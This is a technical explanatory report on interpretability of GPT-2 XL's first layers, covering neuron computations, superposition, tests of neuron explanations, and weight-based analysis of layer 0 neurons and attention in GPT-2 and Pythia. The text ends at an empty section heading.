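# What the first layers of GPT-2 XL do, and why feature analysis often starts there

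## GPT-2 XL, its neurons and its first layers

GPT-2 XL is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It is the largest of four GPT-2 models, which share one design and differ in size. Newer models outperform it, but its weights are public, and it has become a standard model to study in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks.

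Feature analysis of GPT-2 XL often starts with the first few layers. Many neurons there seem to activate on a single token or a short run of tokens, so they look like the easiest place to show that part of a model represents a property of its input. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what a neuron in this model computes and what a researcher is claiming by saying that it "represents" something.

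### One token's way through the model

Before the model runs, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. OpenAI built this vocabulary by merging sequences of bytes that often occur together. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who introduced GPT-2 in the 2019 paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, noticed that plain merging wasted vocabulary slots on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They therefore prevented merges between different kinds of characters, such as letters and punctuation, but made an exception for spaces. As a result, a common word often has one token with a space in front and another without, and a neuron that activates on one won't necessarily activate on the other.

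The copy of OpenAI's code hosted on DagsHub sets out a token's whole path through the model in under 200 lines. The model looks up the token, such as "Universe", in an embedding table, which has a row of 1,600 learned numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It looks up the token's position in a second table, which has a row for each of the 1,024 possible positions, and adds the two rows. The sum is the first value of the residual stream at that position, a running vector of 1,600 numbers to which every later part of the network adds its output.

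This vector enters layer 0, the first of 48 blocks. The model first applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the 1,600 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each number. The attention layer comes next, and it is the only part of a block that moves information between positions. In GPT-2 XL it has 25 heads, each of which works with vectors of 64 numbers. At the position of "Universe", a head computes a weight for that token and every token before it (a mask excludes later ones), forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, and projects the result back to 1,600 numbers. The model adds the heads' outputs to the residual stream, applies a second LayerNorm, and passes the result to the MLP layer, which contains the block's 6,400 neurons and processes each position separately. The model adds the MLP layer's output to the residual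 stream as well.

Layers 1 to 47 repeat these steps with their own weights. After layer 47, the model applies one more LayerNorm and takes the dot product of the resulting vector with every row of the token embedding table, the same table it used at the start. This gives 50,257 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the vector at the end of the network is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every attention and MLP layer. A neuron in layer 0 can therefore affect the prediction both directly, through its own contribution to that sum, and indirectly, by changing what the 47 later layers compute.

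This report numbers layers from zero, as OpenAI's code does, so GPT-2 XL has layers 0 to 47. The "first layers" are layers 0 to 3, and the "early layers" are roughly the first quarter of the network, layers 0 to 11. This numbering matters when reading results. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how models put the pieces of a split word back together, mainly in Meta's Llama 2 7B, and placed the decisive step at "Layer 1". That is the second block, so a complete round of attention and MLP has already changed the residual stream by then.

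### What a single neuron computes

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It has an input weight vector w_in and an output weight vector w_out, each of 1,600 numbers, and a bias b, which is a single number. If x is the residual stream after the attention layer has added its output, then

activation = GELU(w_in · LayerNorm(x) + b)

and the neuron's contribution to the residual stream is

activation × w_out.

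The MLP layer sums these contributions over all 6,400 neurons and adds one bias vector for the whole layer. Each neuron thus has 3,201 learned numbers. Across 48 layers, the input and output weights total about 983 million, or about 63% of the model's parameters.

GELU is a fixed function that lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. OpenAI's code uses the approximation

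GELU(z) = 0.5z(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(z + 0.044715z³))).

For moderately negative z, the result is slightly below zero, with a minimum of about −0.17. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 is therefore seldom at exactly zero, so saying that a neuron "activates" requires choosing a threshold.

The following example uses invented values and a residual stream of only four numbers. Its LayerNorm has a scale of one and a shift of zero. Let w_in = (2, 1, 0, −1), b = −2 and w_out = (0, 0.5, 0, −1).

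| Token (invented values) | x | LayerNorm(x) | w_in · LayerNorm(x) | With b | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | (3, 3, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 1.95 |
| galaxy | (3, −1, 3, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| table | (−1, 3, 3, −1) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | −2 | −0.05 |

On "Universe" the neuron adds 1.95 × w_out, or about (0, 0.98, 0, −1.95), and the residual stream becomes (3, 3.98, −1, −2.95). On the other two tokens it adds almost nothing. The dot product measures how closely the normalized vector lines up with w_in, and the bias sets how close the match must be for the neuron to activate. If b were −1 instead of −2, "galaxy" would produce an activation of 0.84, and the neuron would activate on both words. Doubling x wouldn't change the activation, because LayerNorm removes scale.

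A token detector is a neuron that activates on one token or a small set of tokens, whatever the context. In the real model, x also contains the position embedding and information that attention has added from earlier tokens, so even a good token detector's activation varies between occurrences of the same token.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model is claimed to represent. Candidates include "this token is Universe" and "this text is Python code", the latter from Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Nanda adds two conditions based on how researchers use the word. The model must actually represent the property internally, not just be able to. The property must also hold across many inputs, so "is this a dog" qualifies but "is this the specific picture in the training set" does not.

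Ferrando and colleagues give a mathematical reason to look for features in single neurons. Without GELU, the MLP layer would simply multiply its input by two matrices, xW₁W₂. For any rotation O, one could then replace W₁ by W₁O and W₂ by O⁻¹W₂, and the output would be identical although every hidden unit had changed, so no single unit would mean anything in particular. GELU acts on each hidden number separately, so a rotation before it can no longer be undone after it. This makes the individual neurons special directions, and features have some tendency to line up with them. Neurons are therefore more likely to be meaningful on their own, though not all of them necessarily are.

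Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated features. Which features count as unrelated is partly a matter of judgment. With the looser bias, the invented neuron above responds to "Universe" and "galaxy", and one could describe it as a detector of two tokens or of a single astronomical theme. If it also responded to "mortgage", few people would hesitate to call it polysemantic.

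Superposition is one explanation for why polysemantic neurons exist. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. For instance, four neurons could represent six features if each feature activated a different pair. As long as only one feature occurs at a time, the active pair identifies it. But each neuron responds to three features, so someone who examined it alone would find it polysemantic. When two features occur together, the active neurons can fail to show which two they are, so superposition suits features that are rare.

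Tokens are rare in this sense, and GPT-2 XL has 50,257 of them but only 6,400 neurons per layer. A separate detector neuron for each token would fill nearly eight layers, so layer 0 cannot contain one for every token. It does not need to, because the embedding already distinguishes the tokens before any neuron acts. The architecture allows detectors for only some tokens, neurons that several tokens share, and codes spread over many neurons, so measurement is needed to find out which of these training produced.

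### "This neuron represents X"

When researchers say that a neuron represents years, they are making a claim about its inputs, that it activates on years and on nothing else. They usually also suggest a claim about its effects, that the model uses the neuron when it processes a year. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) built a separate test for each claim and applied both to neurons of GPT-2 XL.

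Their observational test treats a concept as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" is the set "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and the test data also include strings outside the set, such as "pizza". The claim is true of a neuron if its activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no other. It fails if the neuron is inactive on "2001", for example, or active on "pizza".

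Researchers test the claim about effects with an intervention. They give the model a prompt it can complete correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". They then replace one neuron's activation with the value it has when the prompt contains another year, such as 1999, and leave everything else unchanged. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should now output 2000.

The neuron formula shows why neither test can replace the other. Whether a neuron activates depends on w_in, b and the residual stream that reaches it, while the effect of the activation depends on w_out and all later layers. Two neurons in the same layer with the same w_in and b would have identical activations on every text, but could push the model's predictions in opposite directions. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter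 or might help to count sentences. The texts that activate it would look the same in both cases. A neuron may also track a property faithfully without any later layer using that information, which is why Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses.

The intervention is a hard test to pass, however. If the model spreads the year over thirty neurons, replacing one of them may leave the answer at 2024, even though that neuron carried a thirtieth of the information. This failure would be evidence against the claim that the neuron alone carries the year, but it wouldn't show whether the neuron contributes. Huang and colleagues themselves doubt that single neurons are the right unit of analysis, partly because of superposition.

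### Four sizes, and how XL became a subject

OpenAI trained four GPT-2 models on the same collection of slightly over eight million web documents. They differ as follows.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width of residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 124 million |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 | 355 million |
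| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 20 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 | 1,558 million |

The layers and widths come from Radford and colleagues. The neuron counts follow from OpenAI's code, which makes every MLP layer four times as wide as the residual stream. XL's count of 25 attention heads comes from a page of model settings on the documentation site Mintlify, and a configuration file for a fine-tuned copy of XL on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has the same number. Older texts give the original paper's parameter counts of 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million. OpenAI acknowledges in the notes to its code, also on DagsHub, that these counts were wrong.

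The names cause more serious confusion. Radford and colleagues use "GPT-2" for the largest model only, and OpenAI likewise wrote of the 307,200 neurons "in GPT-2" in its 2023 announcement. But in the software that most researchers use, "gpt2" loads the smallest model. A result about "layer 0 of GPT-2" may therefore concern either of two quite different networks.

OpenAI released the models in stages because it was worried about misuse. By its own account, it released the small model in February 2019, the medium one in May, and the large one about six months after the first. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the release of XL to 5 November. Because OpenAI released the code and weights, anyone with a suitable computer could read every weight, record every activation and change any part of the model.

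For some years this did not set XL apart, because it was also true of the smaller GPT-2 models. Then, on 9 May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which included an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, written by the much larger GPT-4. OpenAI also released its records of each neuron's activations, filed by layer and neuron number. This made XL the GPT-2 model with a public catalogue of all its neurons, where a researcher could look up any neuron in layer 0.

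Most close work on layer 0 has used GPT-2 Small instead of XL, which takes more compute to run and is harder to analyze. The introductory demonstration for TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, loads Small as its example. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the inner features of models, lists six releases from December 2023 to July 2024 on its *GPT2-Small* page. Most are collections of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

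How far a finding about GPT-2 Small carries over to XL is an open question in each case. The two models share a vocabulary, a design and their training text, which is a reason to expect similar first layers. But layer 0 is one of 12 layers in Small and one of 48 in XL, so Small has far fewer later layers that could do any given piece of work instead. Small also has about sixteen vocabulary tokens for every neuron in a layer, compared with about eight in XL, and even all of Small's neurons together are too few to give each token its own detector. If models share neurons among features because they have too few neurons, layer 0 of Small should show more sharing than layer 0 of XL, and a neuron that looks polysemantic in Small may have cleaner counterparts in XL.

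## Why the first layers should be easier to study

The design of GPT-2 XL alone gives researchers a reason to begin at layer 0. Close to the input, the model has done little processing of the text, so a component there can respond to only a limited range of things, and researchers may hope to check all of them. This argument holds exactly for the vectors that enter layer 0, but only partly for the layer's neurons, which come after attention.

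### How many inputs there are

Each vector that enters layer 0 is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. GPT-2 XL has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so only 51,463,168 such vectors are possible. When a component combines several tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of cases by 50,257. The last column below assumes a machine that processes a million cases a second.

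| What varies | Number of cases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 50,257 | 0.05 seconds |
| One token and its position | 51 million | 51 seconds |
| Two tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| Three tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
| Four tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |
| A full window of 1,024 tokens | about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ | |

A thousand such machines could still get through the triples in a day or two, but not through the sequences of four.

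A complete list is valuable because "this neuron activates on Universe and on nothing else" is a claim about every possible input, and a sample of text cannot rule out a rare exception. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of EleutherAI's Pythia models, describes this difficulty for neurons that seemed to respond only to French text. Showing that they respond to nothing else would require searching billions of tokens, and the search could still miss a sufficiently rare trigger. A component that receives a single token has only 50,257 possible inputs, so every one can be tested.

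### What reaches a neuron in layer 0

In GPT-2, the attention layer of a block runs before the MLP layer, so a neuron in layer 0 already receives some context. At the first position of a text, attention can use only one token, so 50,257 cases, one for each token in the vocabulary, still cover every possible input. Each later position adds a token and multiplies the number of cases by 50,257, so an exhaustive check is practical only for the first two of the 1,024 positions.

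The first position may also be unrepresentative of the others. The LessWrong forum project *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* found that the first position's embedding in GPT-2 Small has much larger variance than those of other positions. LayerNorm scales the whole vector down to a standard size, so the token contributes a smaller share of the vector there than elsewhere.

The raw count does make the problem look worse than it is, because one can list most parts of the neuron's input separately. Let z be the number that goes into GELU. Then

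z = (T + P + A) / σ + b.

Here T is the dot product of the neuron's input weights with the current token's embedding, P is their dot product with the position's embedding, and A is their dot product with whatever attention has added. These input weights already include LayerNorm's learned scale and its subtraction of the mean. σ is the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, and b is the sum of the fixed terms.

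T has 50,257 possible values and P has 1,024, so 51,281 numbers per neuron cover all 51 million pairs. Even A consists largely of parts that one can list, because each head adds up vectors from the current token and the earlier ones, and each vector depends only on one token and its position. The attention weights are harder to list because softmax makes each token's weight depend on all the other tokens the head can attend to, and σ depends on the whole sum.

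How much this matters in practice depends on the size of A. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) compared layers at different depths in GPT-2 models (including GPT-2 XL), Pythia and Microsoft's Phi, and found that attention added larger vectors than the MLP did in the first few layers. The comparison was with the MLP's output, not the token embedding, but it gives no reason to treat A as small. The paper also found that attention goes more to the previous five tokens in early layers than in later ones. This narrows the relevant context, though a token and the five before it can still form about 1.6 × 10²⁸ combinations.

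### Pythia's first MLP receives one token

Pythia's blocks have a different layout. If x is the residual stream at the start of a block, then, leaving out the LayerNorm before each component, the two designs are

GPT-2: y = x + attention(x), then output = y + MLP(y)

Pythia: output = x + attention(x) + MLP(x).

*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced these models, gives training efficiency as the reason for running attention and the MLP in parallel. As a side effect, A disappears from the formula for the first MLP. P disappears too, because Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which bring in position by changing the attention calculation, instead of adding position embeddings from a table. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) explains this method for an earlier model.

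For a neuron in Pythia's layer 0, this leaves z = T/σ + b, where σ depends only on the token. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) reports that the Pythia models it tested have a vocabulary of 50,304 entries, so a table of 50,304 numbers describes such a neuron completely. No comparable table exists for a layer 0 neuron in GPT-2 XL.

Results about "layer 0" in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore not equivalent. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* left Pythia's layer 0 out of its analysis of short phrases, since a neuron that receives only one token cannot detect a phrase, and took its examples from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. In GPT-2, a layer 0 neuron could detect a phrase. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer severely damages a model's predictions. They consider that layer an extension of the embedding, a description they say suits Pythia best.

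### Few earlier steps, and labels that cost nothing

In GPT-2 XL, a neuron in layer 0 comes after only 25 attention heads. A neuron in layer 47 comes after 1,200 heads and 300,800 other neurons, any of which may have changed the vector it receives. A full explanation of why the layer 47 neuron activates would have to cover at least some of them.

The short path also makes the input weights easier to interpret. A token's direct effect on a layer 0 neuron depends on the dot product of the neuron's input weights with the token's row of the embedding table, so a researcher can rank all 50,257 tokens by how strongly they drive the neuron without running the model. A researcher can do the same calculation for a neuron in layer 30, but by then 61 attention and MLP layers have added their outputs, and the directions that drive the neuron may no longer resemble token embeddings.

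Even in layer 0 the ranking is an approximation, because it leaves out A and σ. The LessWrong project gives one example of the error that LayerNorm can cause. It estimated attention scores in GPT-2 Small using average values in place of the true variances, and the estimates came out 0.5 to 1 too low. This is mostly harmless for attention, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But a neuron's activation depends on the actual value of its input, and a shift of 1 was enough to make the invented "Universe" neuron activate on "galaxy" too.

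Labels are another advantage. To test whether a neuron detects "Universe", one has to know where "Universe" occurs, and a program can find this out without any judgment. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, built several hundred automatic tests on this principle. They applied them to retrained versions of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which share the original designs but started from different random weights. Each test gives every token a yes or a no, for instance on whether it contains a digit, and the score is the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the label accounts for:

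score = 1 − [(1 − β) · Var(activation | no) + β · Var(activation | yes)] / Var(activation)

where β is the fraction of tokens with a yes. A neuron with an activation of 2 on every "Universe" and 0 elsewhere scores 1 for the label "is Universe". If it is just as active on one other, equally rare token, the score drops to about one half.

Topics were harder to test for. Gurnee and colleagues used document types and a set of hand-labelled topics, and they concede that this leaves many interpretable neurons undiscovered. Any finding that early neurons are more interpretable than late ones may therefore partly reflect which labels were available. For example, a neuron in layer 20 that tracked sarcasm would fail every test built from the vocabulary, and it would look uninterpretable only because nobody had labels for sarcasm.

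A short list of inputs may not lead to simple neurons. Only one token can occupy a position, and only one two-token phrase can end there. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* argues that such mutually exclusive features are especially well suited to superposition. So the property that makes tokens and phrases easy to list also makes it easy for a model to represent many of them with the same neurons. The same study found early Pythia neurons that activated on many unrelated phrases. Even a complete list of what activates such a neuron might not provide a short description of it.

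### The output side

A neuron's effect on the prediction is easiest to read in the last layers. What a neuron in layer 47 adds to the residual stream passes through one LayerNorm and is then multiplied by the token table. The dot products of the neuron's output weights with the rows of that table therefore show, to a good approximation, which tokens it makes more or less likely. This way, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a retrained GPT-2 Medium that raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Neurons with such a clear effect on a group of tokens became common only after about the middle of the network.

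GPT-2 XL has 1,175 attention heads and 300,800 neurons in the layers after layer 0. Researchers can still multiply a layer 0 neuron's output weights by the token table, but the result is ambiguous because GPT-2 uses the same table to read tokens in and to score the next one. If the output weights point towards the row for "Universe", the neuron may be raising the probability that "Universe" comes next or reinforcing the information that the current token is "Universe". The Pythia models have separate tables for the two jobs, and *Pythia*, the paper that introduced them, cites easier interpretability research as the reason.

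Some neurons have effects that do not concern the vocabulary. In layer 4 of a retrained GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues examined a neuron that influences one attention head in layer 5. When they removed the neuron's positive activation from that head's input, the head attended less to the first token of the text, and its output grew. A head that attends only to the first token adds very little to the residual stream, so the neuron reduces the head's output by increasing its attention to that token. The researchers found this by comparing the output weights of neurons with the weights of the heads. The tokens that activate the neuron and its dot products with the token table would not have revealed it.

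The first layers therefore make it easier to check which inputs activate a neuron that is claimed to represent years, but the neuron's effects are harder to establish there than almost anywhere else in the model.

### How researchers justify starting there

The best-known precedent comes from image recognition research. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) grouped the neurons in the first five layers of a network that classifies photographs. They called early vision "particularly easy to study" because it is close to the input, its circuits are only a few layers deep, and it has relatively few neurons (1,056 in those five layers). They described a progression from neurons that detect edges and colour contrast in the first layer to neurons that detect curves, small circles and triangles in later layers.

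Like those five vision layers, the first layers of GPT-2 XL are close to the input and their circuits are short, but they have many more neurons. Layer 0 alone has 6,400, as many as layer 40 and about six times as many as the five vision layers combined. Attention in layer 0 can also bring in a token from a thousand positions back, whereas an early vision neuron responds to a small patch of the image.

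The vision results were also less clear-cut than the reasoning behind them. Olah and colleagues described the features of the first layer as messy, and guessed that the training signal had not reached it well. They had low confidence in some of their neuron families, and by the fifth layer they found many neurons they could not describe simply.

The LessWrong project gives reasons specific to language models. Before the first attention layer, no token has affected any other, so all the data depend on the embeddings. The project also argues that there have been too few nonlinear steps by then for complicated concepts to form. It aims to use an understanding of layer 0 to analyze layer 1, then each later layer in turn. It works from the weights rather than sample texts so that its conclusions will not depend on the kind of text the model was trained on.

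This plan got quite far with attention in GPT-2 Small. The score a head gives to a pair of tokens depends only on those two tokens and their positions, so the author could go through all 2.5 billion token pairs for a head. Some of the 12 heads favour the missing pieces of a split word, and others favour earlier copies of the current token. The published part stops before the MLP, so it contains no evidence about neurons. But if its account of the heads is right, the layer 0 neurons in GPT-2 Small receive a good deal more than the identity of the current token, which weakens the author's own case for expecting only simple concepts there.

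### Gated neurons in newer models

GPT-2's age is an advantage in one respect, because its neurons are simpler than those of most current models. Many newer models use gated neurons, which have two input weight vectors instead of one. The usual type is SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have it. For a normalized residual stream x, Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the formula, leaving out biases, as

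activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU. In GPT-2, a strong activation is always positive, so a neuron either adds its output vector or does very little. A gated neuron can also subtract its output vector. If w_gate · x and w_in · x are both 2, the activation is about 3.5. If w_in · x is −2 instead, the activation is about −3.5. If w_gate · x is −1 and w_in · x is −2, the activation is positive, about 0.54.

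To call such a neuron a token detector, we would have to say which combination of signs the token produces. We can't assume that the two input vectors point the same way, because in the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, many neurons had input vectors that were nearly at right angles. These vectors still seemed to represent the same concept, as if the neuron detected it twice.

A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows that a quick look can mislead. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, knew from its weights that it pushes the prediction towards "again", and that both of its input vectors point roughly away from "again". They therefore expected the dot products of these two vectors with the neuron's input to have the same sign most of the time. But on a sample of about 20 million tokens, the gate's dot product was positive and the other was negative in 67.7% of cases. The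 clearest pattern appeared when both were negative, which happened 17% of the time. The strongest of these activations often came where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". A list of the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed them.

Gating does not affect the enumeration argument, since the input to a first layer is still a token. But each token now gives two numbers per neuron, so a rule of the form "active above this threshold" no longer describes what the neuron does. Methods developed on GPT-2's neurons therefore need some revision to work on a model such as Llama 3.

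### GPT-2 Small or GPT-2 XL?

Most of the evidence that researchers commonly start with GPT-2 concerns GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), one of the best-known studies in the field, traced how 26 of GPT-2 Small's attention heads together pick the right name to finish a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the key to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 Small as one of four models and describes it as extensively studied, but warns that it may work in qualitatively different ways from larger models. OpenAI catalogued XL's neurons, but its later Transformer Debugger concentrates on Small.

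The case for studying XL in particular is narrower, and rests on its being an established subject for research on written explanations of neurons. But OpenAI's catalogue covers all 48 layers without singling out the first. Lad and colleagues included XL as one of four sizes and intervened on whole layers. Detailed work that begins with the neurons in layer 0 of XL is hard to find, and the two explicit arguments for starting near the input come from work on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small. The architectural part of those arguments also applies to XL, but it does not show whether XL's first-layer neurons are simple.

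## What the weights of the first layer show

The architecture limits which inputs can reach a neuron in layer 0, and the trained weights determine which of those inputs activate it. The weights stay the same whatever text the model processes, so researchers can study them without choosing sample texts. In GPT-2 Small, researchers have used this approach to find attention heads that attend to the missing piece of a split word, and first-layer neurons that respond to the topic or dialect of the surrounding text.

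### Ranking tokens by a neuron's input weights

To find the tokens that drive a layer 0 neuron, a researcher takes each token's row of the embedding table, normalizes it as the LayerNorm before the MLP would, and computes its dot product with the neuron's input weights. Sorting the resulting 50,257 scores ranks the tokens. A single matrix multiplication can produce the scores for all 6,400 neurons in layer 0 of GPT-2 XL, about 322 million in total.

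The invented neuron from earlier has w_in = (2, 1, 0, −1), b = −2, and a LayerNorm with scale one and shift zero. Its vocabulary now has four tokens, and the very rare token "zyx" has an unusually large embedding.

| Token (invented values) | Embedding | Standard deviation | Normalized embedding | Score without normalizing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | (3, 3, −1, −1) | 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 10 | 4 |
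| zyx | (16, −8, −2, −2) | 9 | (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) | 26 | 2.67 |
| galaxy | (3, −1, 3, −1) | 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 6 | 2 |
| table | (−1, 3, 3, −1) | 2 | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 |

With the bias added and GELU applied, the neuron's activation would be 1.95 on "Universe", 0.50 on "zyx", and at or below zero on the other two tokens. On this evidence, it is a "Universe" detector that also responds weakly to the rare token "zyx". A researcher who skipped the normalization would have called it a "zyx" detector.

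The same mistake is easy to make with real embeddings. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that the embeddings of rare tokens in GPT-2 Small tend to have a larger variance (the rank correlation between variance and frequency is −0.63). Dividing each embedding by its standard deviation makes them all practically equal in length, but some distortions remain. McCormick (2025) compared the input and output weights of every MLP neuron with the vocabulary, and found that the closest matches were often all very frequent tokens or all very rare ones. He filtered out these results, along with word fragments, which makes the lists easier to read but would also hide a neuron that really does detect "the" or a fragment such as "iens".

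The ranking also leaves out part of the neuron's input. It keeps the token's contribution T in the formula z = (T + P + A) / σ + b, but drops the contributions of position (P) and attention (A) and computes σ from the embedding alone. If attention adds (0, 2, −2, 0) at an occurrence of "galaxy", the residual stream becomes (3, 1, 1, −1) and the neuron's activation is 2.2, higher than the ranking predicts for "Universe".

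The error in σ can matter even when attention adds a vector orthogonal to w_in. For example, the dot product of w_in with (2, −2, −2, 2) is zero, but if attention adds this vector to "Universe", the standard deviation rises from 2 to 2.83 and the activation falls from 1.95 to 0.66.

In GPT-2 Small, the error in σ seems to be the lesser problem. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) reports that LayerNorm scales the first MLP's input by an amount that varies little for a given current token and position. A researcher could therefore estimate σ for each token and position in advance. The larger gap is A, and filling it requires knowing which earlier tokens the attention heads attend to.

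### How the first attention layer scores tokens

Kamoda and colleagues split the attention scores in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small into six terms, using only the model's weights. At position i, an attention head can attend to i and any earlier position. Its score for one of these positions, j, is the dot product of a query vector computed at i and a key vector computed at j. The model divides each score by 8, the square root of 64, the number of entries in a query vector. Softmax then turns the results into attention weights.

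Apart from the division by σ, LayerNorm consists of fixed linear operations and a fixed shift. These can be absorbed into the head's own weights. If x stands for the residual stream already divided by its σ, the query and key are

q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q and k_j = x_j W_K + b_K.

Multiplying them gives

score = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ + b_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ + q_i b_Kᵀ.

The last term does not depend on j, so it adds the same amount to every score that the head computes at position i. Softmax responds only to differences between scores, and the term drops out. (The key bias b_K therefore has no effect on the model at all.) With M = W_Q W_Kᵀ and c = b_Q W_Kᵀ, this leaves

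score = x_i M x_jᵀ + c x_jᵀ.

The algebra so far works in any layer. But in layer 0, the residual stream is just a token embedding e plus a position embedding p, so x_i = (e_i + p_i) / σ_i. Substituting this for both positions gives four products from the first term and two from the second.

| Term | What it depends on | What Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| e_i M e_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | Both tokens | Links pieces of words and names in some heads, identical tokens in others |
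| p_i M p_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | Both positions | Rises and falls in waves, and favours nearby positions |
| p_i M e_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | Current position, attended token | Small effect |
| e_i M p_jᵀ / σ_i σ_j | Current token, attended position | Small effect |
| c e_jᵀ / σ_j | Attended token | Large effect; favours rare tokens in several heads |
| c p_jᵀ / σ_j | Attended position | Rises almost linearly with position |

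The size of each effect was estimated by subtracting one term at a time from the scores and measuring how much the attention weights changed on real text. Even the terms that seem to concern only tokens depend slightly on position, because σ includes the position embedding.

The first term matters most for split words. Kamoda and colleagues took the second token of a word or name and, for each head, ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the head links it to that second token. For "iens", heads 4 and 7 both ranked " sap" first, which completes " sapiens", and head 7 ranked "Al" second, which completes "Aliens". For "tarian", head 4 ranked "Liber" first. The heads also link whole words that form names and compounds. In head 7, " Albert" came first for " Einstein", " North" for " Korea" and " aluminum" for " chloride".

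They chose these examples by hand, but they also tested every head on the full vocabulary. For each current token, they compared the head's ranking with how often each token comes directly before the current one in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They scored the match by AUROC, which is 1 if the common predecessors all rank above the others and about 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance. The averages ranged from 0.88 for head 7 to 0.29 for head 5, with head 11 at 0.81 and head 6 at 0.79. Head 1, which scored 0.40, links tokens most strongly to themselves, and few words are written twice in a row.

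The AUROC counts every common pair, including ordinary ones such as "of the", so a high value means that a head favours likely predecessors in general, not just the missing pieces of split words. Head 4, for example, supplied two of the best word-piece examples, but its average AUROC is only 0.69.

The rest of the attention pattern comes from position. The last term in the table rises steadily with j. A head cannot attend to later positions, so at position 200 this term is highest for position 200 itself and next highest for position 199. The wave-like term also peaks close to the current position. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied softmax, the waves almost disappeared and the weight was concentrated on the nearest tokens. GPT-2 learned this bias toward nearby tokens from data, whereas some other models have a distance penalty built in.

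At position 500 in OpenWebText, head 7's actual attention weights were much as its position terms predicted. Head 1 attended mostly to the current token, because identical tokens raised its attention scores far more than position did.

The same analysis may explain why heads in GPT-2 so often attend to the first token. That token's score is negative before it is divided by σ. Because its σ is exceptionally large, the division brings the score close to zero, above the scores of many other tokens. In a long text, the scores of nearby tokens can rise above it again.

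Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that this explains only part of detokenization, which combines the pieces of a split word into one representation. A model should combine "iens" with the token before it but does not need to do this for a whole word, and they did not find what determines when the model combines tokens. They studied one layer of one small model, although later layers also contribute to detokenization. Their derivation relies on GPT-2's table of position embeddings and its query bias, and newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no such biases.

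The six terms describe where a head attends, but not what it then adds to the residual stream, which depends on two other weight matrices. So we also cannot tell from the scores alone whether any neuron in layer 0 detects "sapiens".

### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

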